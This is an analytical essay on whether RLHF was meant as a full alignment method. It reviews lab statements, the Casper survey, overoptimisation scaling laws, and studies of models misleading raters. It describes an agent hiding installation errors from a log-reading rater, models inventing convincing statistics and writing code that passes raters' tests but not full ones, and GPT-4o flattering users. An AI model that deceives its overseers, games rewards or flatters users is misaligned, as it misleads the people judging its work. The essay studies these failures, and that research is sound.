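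OpenAI's 2022 sentence is in one important respect a stronger admission than the 2023 one, which people usually quote to show that the company never relied on RLHF for the long term. In 2022 OpenAI said that it did not expect RLHF to be enough even for AGI. The 2023 sentence is about superintelligence, a word OpenAI said it chose to stress a much higher level of capability than AGI. A method could work for AGI and still fail to scale to superintelligence.

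The bigger change between the two statements is in how much OpenAI thought it still had to discover. In 2022, it thought it could probably get useful help from AI research assistants without fundamentally new ideas. In 2023, it said aligning superintelligence needed "new scientific and technical breakthroughs". These claims do not strictly conflict, since they are about different systems. But both plans depended on an AI system that does alignment research, and OpenAI had clearly become less willing to suggest that its existing methods would be most of what it needed.

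The announcement did not mean that OpenAI was giving up RLHF. The new team would work alongside the people already responsible for making models like ChatGPT safer. This arrangement is equally consistent with RLHF being a stopgap that OpenAI was serious about replacing and with it being a lasting default. The company's later actions distinguish the two.

### Whose views these were

Every one of these papers and posts has Christiano or Leike as an author, so the record is largely that of two people and their teams. It is the right evidence for checking whether RLHF's developers proposed it as a complete solution, because these are the developers in question. They repeatedly described RLHF as a step or a building block, and they were not responding to accusations from their audiences when they did so.

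The record shows less about what everyone else at the companies believed. A research paper gives only its authors' views, and a sentence about long-term risk near the end of a paper on summarising Reddit posts may not have reached anyone who decided what to sell. Some co-authors did become important decision-makers, though. Anthropic's Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 papers. Sutskever signed the 2023 announcement. Senior figures from all three companies had therefore put their names to documents that treat RLHF as incomplete, and they could not plausibly claim to have been unaware that it was.

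This makes it hard to argue that the laboratories naively believed RLHF would align superhuman systems. But if a company has said in writing that its main technique will stop working, it has less excuse for relying on that technique for too long. Critics can therefore use either half of the August 2022 statement.

Christiano's and Hubinger's remarks in 2026 suggest that the position had not changed much. Neither was announcing company policy, so their remarks are weaker evidence than a published plan would be. Christiano was still unsure what would replace RLHF, four years after OpenAI named recursive reward modelling as its main direction.

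## What the word RLHF covers

When Christiano said in 2026 that it was unclear what would replace RLHF, he implied that companies still use it. Other people say that the leading companies moved on more than a year ago. Both can be right, because "RLHF" can mean at least four things:

1. a particular algorithm, in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it
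2. any training on human ratings
3. any training on an overseer's judgement, whether the overseer is a person, an AI system or a person with AI help
4. whatever alignment training companies currently do

Defining RLHF as the algorithm alone is too narrow for most purposes. That definition would exclude Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model, though most people would still call it RLHF. It might even exclude the InstructGPT models that OpenAI's customers used in 2022, because their training differed slightly.

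### Shlegeris's questions

When Buck Shlegeris wrote *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* in December 2022, people were arguing over whether RLHF was a promising alignment strategy or "just capabilities research". He thought they often had different questions in mind, and he tried to separate those questions.

One plan is to build AGI using RLHF with unaided human raters. Shlegeris called this the baseline in which "we didn't really try much at all", and equated it with Cotra's naive safety effort. He thought it would probably go badly, but that training only on automated rewards, such as a long series of maths problems, might be worse. He doubted that many alignment researchers "are seriously proposing" the baseline, and pointed out that OpenAI's plan emphasised AI help for human evaluators.

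Shlegeris thought fine-tuning on some overseer's evaluations would very likely be part of a reasonable plan. The best plan he knew of used feedback from people assisted by AI and software, and it included a red team to search for inputs on which the model behaves very badly.

Shlegeris was less sure that this made RLHF an "alignment plan". He compared it to backpropagation, the calculation that shows how to adjust a network's numbers during training. Any plan will probably use backpropagation, but nobody calls it an alignment technique. He added that a developer who wanted AGI as fast as possible, and didn't care whether it was aligned, would plausibly use RLHF too. This weakens the argument from deployment, because if careful and careless developers would both use RLHF, a company's use of it reveals little about its plans for alignment.

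Shlegeris wrote that better RLHF would "surely not" be a solid plan, because it would leave both the oversight problem and the catastrophe problem unsolved. But other methods would become more practical if they needed thousands of careful judgements instead of millions.

A commenter called JanB thought this understated the benefit, because if models learned from fewer judgements, developers could afford experts with plenty of time to deliberate. JanB expected that to work at least as well as several rounds of debate or recursive reward modelling with hurried non-experts. "Unaided human feedback" can therefore mean anything from a contractor looking at a video clip for three seconds to a specialist studying a question for a week.

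Shlegeris used "RLHF" to mean reinforcement learning on feedback from any overseer. He asked in passing whether that was unreasonable, and said he didn't really care about the terminology.

### Davidad's objections

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, thought the post spent most of its effort on two questions that hardly anyone disputes: whether RLHF in the narrow sense is sufficient for alignment (it clearly isn't) and whether it is useful in a very broad sense (it clearly is). People do dispute whether researchers should work on schemes that use RLHF as a building block, such as recursive oversight. Shlegeris had answered that he expected much of the best alignment research to be of this kind, but had given almost no argument for it. Davidad worried that careful reasoning about the undisputed questions would make readers trust this answer too.

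Shlegeris replied that he hadn't intended this. He said that people do conflate the questions, and that some of his other answers are controversial to some readers. He was right that people conflate them, and this was still causing confusion in 2026. But his reply doesn't supply the missing argument. Someone can agree that unaided raters are inadequate and that overseer feedback is useful for many things, and still doubt that recursive oversight will work.

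Segerie's compendium credits davidad with the distinction between a "Vanilla-RLHF-Plan" and "Broadly-Construed-RLHF". The vanilla plan is the narrow use of RLHF that Segerie criticised, while the broad version uses RLHF as a building block. Segerie meant his list of problems as things the broad version should fix. The distinction makes it easier to see what a critic is attacking, but "broad RLHF" is hardly a plan until someone specifies the other components.

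Davidad also pointed out a change of meaning in the middle of an argument. Shlegeris had asked whether training on an overseer's evaluations is frightening, since it selects for models that look aligned. He answered that it is, but said he knew of no compelling alternative, because training on a reward signal is "basically all of machine learning". Davidad objected that the worry is about human feedback, the question was about overseer feedback, and the answer was about any reward signal. Shlegeris admitted to conflating the last two, though he didn't think it affected the situation much.

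It does affect how much his defence covers. Even if developers have to use rewards, they may not have to reward human approval. Davidad suggested training a model to achieve formally specified goals inside a simulation of the real world. People would revise the goals if they disliked the results, but training would never push the model to make those people misjudge it. Another commenter, Robert Kirk, doubted that this was an alignment method. He argued that either the formal goals omit most of what people care about, or someone has to work out how to write all of it down, which is the original problem. He also thought some pressure to look good would remain, because people would keep the goals whose results they liked. Davidad did not claim to have shown that his idea was practical.

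### A fault in the algorithm

Some criticisms are about the algorithm itself. Davidad gave one when he compared RLHF with filtering, in which a developer generates many outputs and keeps those that score best. Raters tend to prefer an impressive invented answer to "I don't know". In ordinary writing, however, text that looks well reasoned is more likely to be so, and a model trained to predict text preserves some of that connection. Filtering chooses among outputs that still have it. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and davidad thought it could make answers look more impressive while breaking the connection between how they look and whether they are true.

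Shlegeris saw no general reason for training with a KL penalty to be worse than filtering. Ideal training of this kind only reweights the starting model's outputs, which resembles a softer kind of filtering.

A commenter, LawrenceC, agreed, provided the reward contains no huge errors. Suppose a model can write a million normal sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one bad sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Filtering for rewards above 99 leaves about 10,000 normal sentences and the bad one, so the model produces the bad sentence about once in 10,000 samples.

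Reinforcement learning does much worse here. If all the sentences are equally likely at the start, the exact solution requires $\beta$ to be about 7,200 to bring the bad sentence down to half of all outputs. The penalty is then so strong that the model learns almost nothing from the rewards. The best normal sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, since $e^{100/7200} \approx 1.014$.

A developer could fix this fault by capping rewards at 100, without changing the raters. When Shlegeris mentioned an experiment in which filtering and reinforcement learning gave similar results, davidad answered that he was worried instead about the gap between the button a person clicks and the verdict a whole research group would reach with unlimited time and assistance. He distinguished both from the learned reward. Neither capping the reward nor switching to filtering narrows the gap between the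 click and the verdict.

### What Bentham's Bulldog meant

The broadest meaning caused a misunderstanding in 2026. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The figure is low partly because he gave a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment by default, if developers "just do RLHF hard enough".

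Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, took the word "RLHF" literally in his reply, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He put the chance that developers would make meaningful use of RLHF to build superintelligence below 70%, since human feedback is expensive and the field might change its methods several times first. He also raised the familiar objection that RLHF rewards flattery, and wrote that if slaveholders had used it, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery.

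A commenter called 1a3orn objected that Bentham's Bulldog was using "RLHF" to stand for current alignment methods in general. The review defined the default case as building superintelligence with "roughly the methods we're currently using (RLHF)". Harms asked Bentham's Bulldog, who confirmed the broader usage, and Harms added a correction. Another participant still thought that the review used the word inconsistently and that its author might be confused about the techniques.

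The definition affects the 2.6% as well as the argument. Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five chances of things going wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026$$

The first 0.3 is the chance that "RLHF" fails, and the second is the chance that more sophisticated alignment methods also fail. The more methods "RLHF" includes, the fewer remain for the second factor, and a reader could easily count the same method's chance of success twice. With only one of these factors, the total would be 8.6%, more than three times as high.

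1a3orn also said that nobody at a leading laboratory still used RLHF "in the old dumb sense", and that critics should therefore address the methods that had replaced it. That demand is fair if the claim about laboratories is true, but 1a3orn cited no company documents to support it. Harms also cited none when he wrote that most computing power goes to pretraining, AI feedback and automatically checked rewards. He qualified a related claim about Claude with "at least back when these details were public".

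### What developers have added to human ratings

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to produce the labels for harmlessness, which people had also provided in the company's earlier work. The model received the same comparison that a contractor would have seen, along with a written principle, and answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better. Using a range of principles gave a noticeably more robust reward model than using the same one for every label. The researchers wrote that the reinforcement learning that followed was "identical to RLHF".

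Whether this counts as RLHF depends on how the term is defined. The algorithm is the same and an overseer still judges, but people supply only some of the judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats RLAIF as distinct from RLHF and describes Constitutional AI as having no annotators. In Anthropic's 2022 version, only the harmlessness labels were produced without annotators.

People still influence the rest by writing the principles. Human judgement therefore comes in earlier and from fewer people, who decide on rules instead of thousands of individual cases. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that the principles are specific enough to carry some of their designers' preferences, whereas instructions to human raters often give very little detail. A variant called Inverse Constitutional AI uses a model to extract principles from people's existing annotations.

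*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes replacing human feedback with AI feedback as trading noise for bias. It calls human feedback "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback the reverse, so with AI feedback a flawed principle will affect the trained model consistently and efficiently. The paper understates the bias of human raters, who also make consistent mistakes, as OpenAI's early summary raters did, but its warning about AI judges is sound. It also reports that basic RLAIF made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, which led some researchers to recommend mixing human and AI feedback.

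Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method on 1a3orn's list, trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Here too, people write the policy, but they don't have to rate every answer.

Automatically checked rewards depart further from RLHF. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether a maths answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* contrasts such tasks with those that have no right answer, such as choosing the better poem or the kinder tone, for which developers use preferences. On that description, RLVR supplements preference training but can't replace it, because no program can check whether an answer was kind.

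The use of AI labels in place of human ones is well documented from 2022 onward. It is much less clear how much of a leading model's training in 2026 still depends on human ratings.

### "People cannot judge superhuman work"

This criticism doesn't apply to the algorithm itself, because the objective is the same no matter who makes the comparisons. It applies only if unaided people made them, which depends on how a company uses the algorithm.

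The criticism of training on human ratings holds when raters work alone and can't detect the flaws in what they rate. It applies equally to filtering and Direct Preference Optimization. It doesn't cover superhuman results that people can still recognise as good. If the raters have AI help, the criticism also depends on that help being inadequate or misleading.

If the overseer is an AI system, the statement can be true and the training can still work. A homeowner can rely on an inspector without understanding wiring, given some reason to trust the inspector. The critic therefore needs a further premise, that people will have no good way to check an AI judge. This is plausible for very advanced systems, because people who can read a constitution may still be unable to tell whether a judge applied it correctly to work that none of them can follow. But to establish the premise, a critic would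 have to show that indirect checks, such as testing the judge on cases with known answers, fail too.

The criticism doesn't apply to all current alignment training, because a program can check some of the results. A proof that passes a formal checker is valid even if nobody understands it. But someone still has to choose what to check, and code can pass every test and still do something harmful that the tests didn't cover. Much of what people mean by good behaviour has no automatic check, and there the criticism applies, though the premise it needs depends on the overseer.

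The catastrophe problem depends less on how RLHF is defined because, as JanB pointed out, recursive reward modelling has it too. A critic who relies on this problem can leave the meaning of "RLHF" unsettled, but has to explain why RLHF is more dangerous than the methods meant to succeed it. JanB thought people very rarely made that case.

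## The 2023 survey of RLHF's flaws and the experiments since

Casper and colleagues' 2023 survey of RLHF's flaws covers more than 250 papers. They define RLHF fairly narrowly, as requiring a separate reward model, which excludes Direct Preference Optimization. The survey's 32 authors include Segerie, who had compiled his own list of problems, and David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2018 DeepMind paper on reward modelling.

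### Tractable and fundamental problems

The survey sorts 23 problems by where in the process they arise, and labels each one "tractable" or "fundamental".

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a fundamental problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | People cannot evaluate hard tasks well |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Optimising an imperfect reward leads the model to exploit its errors |
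| Policy | 4 | 2 | A policy can behave badly in use even if every reward in training was correct |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 | None |

A problem is tractable if better methods could deal with it within RLHF. It is fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. (A misprint in two places drops a "not", so that RLHF appears able to solve the fundamental problems fully. The survey's discussion has it the right way round.)

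The test is a poor guide to how serious a problem is. Casper and colleagues call careless mistakes by raters tractable, even though no developer will ever eliminate them. They call the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback fundamental because every budget is finite, but that is true of any method that pays people to judge. They also say that the difficulty of representing a diverse society with one reward is a limitation of AI alignment itself. A critic therefore can't treat the ten fundamental problems as ten reasons to prefer another method, since several of them would affect that method too. Casper and colleagues describe the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as soft and some of their own labels as marginal.

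One of the problems the survey calls fundamental is that feedback that is easy to give carries little information. Casper and colleagues imagine that actions of type A are always worth 1 to a rater. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks they are worth nothing. The rater therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula would give A a reward about 0.4 higher than B. If the starting model chose each equally often, training with $\beta = 0.25$ would make it choose A 84% of the time. Yet B is worth 4 on average, even by the rater's own impressions. Numerical scores would reveal this, but people find scores harder to give and use them less consistently. The problem is fundamental only in a fairly mild sense, since a developer could reduce it a good deal by asking raters a different question.

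The claim that people cannot evaluate hard tasks well is much closer to the main dispute. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. In another, people overlooked security flaws that AI coding assistants had introduced. Better pay and longer deadlines would help with carelessness, but not with the limits of human intelligence. Developers also could not easily correct for raters' errors afterwards. They could subtract a known bias, such as a tendency to overrate confident answers by a fixed amount, but nobody knows how people would misjudge superhuman work.

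Both experiments used ordinary work, so they show that raters start missing errors well before a model is superhuman. The conclusion about superhuman models rests mainly on the argument about human intelligence, which is hard to dispute if the raters work alone but less clear if they have AI help. The survey's appendix says that solving the problem would mean no longer using human feedback "in the way that RLHF does", while its main text lists AI assistance among the ways to improve RLHF. Someone who sees RLHF as a building block could accept the whole argument and still call the improved version RLHF.

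The survey also classifies as fundamental a problem that others call inner alignment, in which a policy can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards. Casper and colleagues concede that training on a wider range of situations helps, but no finite sample covers every situation a model could meet.

### What the survey says about developers

Nowhere do Casper and colleagues claim that anyone proposed RLHF as a sufficient method. They describe it as the central method of fine-tuning, and say that the aim was to produce safe models and that research and product teams already knew about many of its shortcomings. On what RLHF was for, they quote Christiano's description of it as a "basic solution" that would make harder alignment problems easier to work on. (In announcing the survey they also complained of a "capabilities capture", in which RLHF's effect on capabilities had overshadowed its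 effect on safety.)

The 2023 survey warns that an approach that relies on RLHF without other safety techniques risks doubling down on something flawed. The warning is about RLHF as the working default. A critic can fairly cite the survey as evidence that RLHF was central and has limits, but needs another source to show that a company planned to rely on it alone.

Casper and colleagues recommend several layers of protection that fail in different ways. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous output in ten. If their failures are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three, but if they share the same blind spots, one in ten still does. The paper admits that independent layers may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods. The layers it suggests include training on inputs designed to cause misbehaviour, detecting unusual inputs, outside audits,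 and tools for inspecting a network's internals.

The 2023 survey also recommends that companies disclose, publicly or to auditors, how they chose and trained raters, what kind of feedback they collected, how they tested the reward model, and whether the finished policy can deceive people. These details would help outsiders work out how much of a model's training still depends on unaided human feedback.

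The 2023 survey argues that RLHF needs special caution because it optimises for approval, so many of its failures will be ones that people struggle to notice. This makes experiments difficult to design, because an experimenter who wants to catch such a failure needs a way to tell good outputs from bad without relying on the same raters.

### Pushing too hard on a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by using a reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored the language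 model's responses.

OpenAI's summarisation team had already seen that too much optimisation makes outputs worse. Gao and his colleagues wanted a formula for when this happens. They tried reinforcement learning, and also best-of-$n$, a form of filtering that keeps only the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. They measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence in the RLHF objective, and found that these curves fit the gold score $R$ well:

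$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the training objective) sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Zero is the untrained model's score, so training past the point where a curve returns to zero leaves the model worse than it was at the start, even though its score from the smaller reward model rises steadily.

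Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after looking at results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the decline. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, only half of any gain in score is real, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model will keep rewarding length even after it stops helping.

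Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model. If they do this at $k$ evenly spaced points, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the formula becomes

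$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Taken literally, this makes the highest achievable gold score $k$ times as high. The score cannot keep rising forever, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some value of $k$. Still, the result is a good reason to think developers can manage this kind of failure with fresh data.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train directly on comparisons. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. It is less clear how much human data a developer needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*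 (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of data but did not produce an explicit law for it.

The main limitation is that the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiments measure the gap between a reward model and its raters but not the gap between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and give as an example the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The paper describes RLHF as "a first step towards recursive reward modelling", which is meant to reduce that second gap. Like earlier OpenAI documents, the paper, released a month before ChatGPT, treats RLHF as a building block.

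### Raters who see only part of the work

The survey classifies the robot hand case as tractable because a developer can show raters all the information the policy receives. But an AI agent may read hundreds of web pages or produce thousands of lines of logs, and nobody will look at all of it.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF does in that situation. In their main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

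An example with made-up numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the installation works half the time and is worth 6 when it does. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, a hidden failure is worth −3 because the user doesn't know about it, and not trying is worth 0. A trusting rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, and so values a silent log at −0.3 (10% of −3).

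| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 1.5 | 2.85 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.3 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but with these numbers RLHF will teach the agent to hide them unless the rater thinks at least two thirds of silent logs conceal a failure. A rater who knew exactly what the agent does would not be fooled, because a silent log from an agent that always tries and always hides errors can only mean failure. Lang and colleagues show that perfect knowledge of the policy removes the problem in general, but they consider such knowledge unrealistic.

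They call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The agent looks better than the truly best policy would, and the rater overestimates it by more. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Their example is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

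Their central theorem is that if the policy that scores highest under RLHF is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not share that top score, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. A policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the rater's average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The RLHF policy looks better than the optimal policy but is worse, so it must have either a higher average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average underestimate, which is overjustification.

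The agent doesn't have to plan or intend any of this. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who choose consistently according to what they believe, so real raters could easily do worse. It also applies to Direct Preference Optimization, but it doesn't show how often what looks best differs from what is best, or by how much.

Lang and colleagues prove that accounting for the raters' blind spots fixes this only sometimes, even if the developer knows exactly what a rater believes on seeing each log. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, and the rater thinks the two cases equally likely. Then a rater who values both at 5 makes the same choices as one who values the installation at 10 with suppression and 0 without it. No number of comparisons can rule out the second set of values, and an agent trained on them would learn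 to suppress errors every time.

This impossibility result is limited. No algorithm can recover the right reward from such feedback without further assumptions, but a developer can change the feedback. Lang and colleagues suggest paying for some expensive full inspections, or finding a way to question the agent about what it did. In other cases the feedback does determine the reward, and they prove that small mistakes about the raters' beliefs then cause only small mistakes in the reward. In four toy cases with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three, though they considered one of those successes luck.

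### Do models learn to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters each. One read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten for each program. The researchers used an answer key to check the answers and a full set of automatic tests to check the programs.

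For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched the students' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another.

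RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people became much more likely to accept wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
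| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first setting, the readers ended up doing worse than chance, since they were wrong more than half the time. The trained model invented convincing statistics and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. In the programming setting, the trained model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

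Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that the problem came from the faulty rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment is often cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults when they tried to build on it, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable after the cut. The reward models received none of the story. So the model usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers against the story, which left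 it to earn reward by sounding convincing. All three researchers accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll was also an author of the 2023 survey.

Of the three settings, Chandna and colleagues reran the one with the Chatbot Arena reward. They switched to a newer model, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%.

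They concluded that the missing text fully explained the original failure, but their own follow-up makes this doubtful. When they removed the text again but kept the rest of the new setup, accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. So one of the other changes must also have mattered, and they did not have the computing budget to find out which.

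They also did not repeat the study with human judges. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be unusually persuasive in the other 28%, and the original finding about wrong outputs concerned those cases. In the programming experiment, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the effect. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the other two, but that result is also the only one of the three in which human ratings played no direct part in training.

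That version includes a reply from the original researchers, who said that popular training software commonly cuts long texts and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a rater with no time to check a long source.

The second point is reasonable, and it makes the experiment a good illustration of what happens when the judge lacks the evidence. But it doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack it too. The agent in Lang's example has information that the installation failed and hides it, whereas this model mostly had no such information to hide. A reader also objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice. On balance, the experiment shows that badly informed training can produce persuasive nonsense, but it is much weaker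 evidence about RLHF done competently.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Misbehaviour by a released model is evidence against RLHF only if someone traces it to human feedback. For instance, Lang and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o1 sometimes knowingly gave users false information, but they do not say that human ratings caused this.

A better case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. It made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The following month, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Results from its routine tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the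 model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that cost would push companies to take feedback from their own users, which could bias the feedback. They also noted that models flatter people even before RLHF, that RLHF had not fixed this and sometimes made it worse, and that nobody knew how much of the flattery RLHF caused. OpenAI's explanation links at least one bad case to human approval.

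Chandna and colleagues stress the difference between ratings from users and ratings from hired annotators. The distinction is sensible here because a user who clicks thumbs-up may just be enjoying the compliment, whereas an annotator has instructions and no personal stake in the answer. The GPT-4o episode is therefore better evidence about careless choices of feedback than about the best that human raters can do. People could also recognise the failure once they saw it, so the public quickly noticed the flattery and OpenAI could go back to the earlier version.

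### What carries over to more capable models

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit their rewards more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the larger one did not exploit the reward model any more than the smaller one. But Casper and colleagues cite experiments in several simulated environments in which more capable agents were more likely to exploit a faulty reward. Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes, which is too few to settle the question. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

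Experiments on misled raters have a different limitation because somebody has to know the right answer. The answer key for the stories came from people who had read them without a time limit. A reader with three minutes therefore stands in for a person judging superhuman work, with lack of time substituting for lack of ability. The comparison is useful but could be too optimistic. A company can give a hurried rater another hour or pass a doubtful answer to someone more expert, but it has no one more expert to ask if a model's work is beyond every human expert.

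The rerun by Chandna and colleagues is mildly encouraging for RLHF, because it suggests that honest answers may be the easier way for a model to earn reward when both the model and its judge have the evidence. For much more capable models, the outcome depends mainly on whether the overseer will have evidence it can use. Lang's theorem still applies to such models if its assumptions hold, so enough optimisation will produce inflation, overjustification or both wherever what looks best to the overseer differs from what is best. Any estimate of how large that difference would be for a superhuman system is still a guess.

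These experiments bear less directly on the catastrophe problem. They varied the reward, what the judge could see, or how hard the model was optimized for its reward, and then checked the outputs. Checking outputs would not reveal a model that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to do harm. Casper and colleagues support their worry about such models with general arguments that agents benefit from acquiring power, and with studies of systems that learned the wrong goal from correct rewards.

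## Whether RLHF led to better ways of supervising AI

In July 2023, Jan Leike told Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that scalable oversight was "a natural continuation" of RLHF. If so, there should be some results by now. Since 2022, researchers have tried critiques, debate and related methods on language models, and have measured whether these methods help people or weaker models judge better. Their papers also describe the models and training methods used, so readers can check how much each experiment depended on RLHF.

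### Critiques of summaries and code

OpenAI's August 2022 plan cited a model that helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. That figure comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a long passage. Some raters also saw eight critiques written by the model.

The raters' longer lists might have included bogus complaints, so the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a known flaw. Help raised the share of planted flaws that raters found from 27% to 45%, still less than half, and the share of their complaints that were valid hardly changed.

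Larger models wrote more useful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticize. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' critiques were catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A model may detect that an answer is poor without saying why, so raters can't use its reason to judge the answer.

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people, without reinforcement learning. Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used RLHF in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT and then rate critiques of that code, and they used the ratings to train a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT. It caught more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes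 on each program. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

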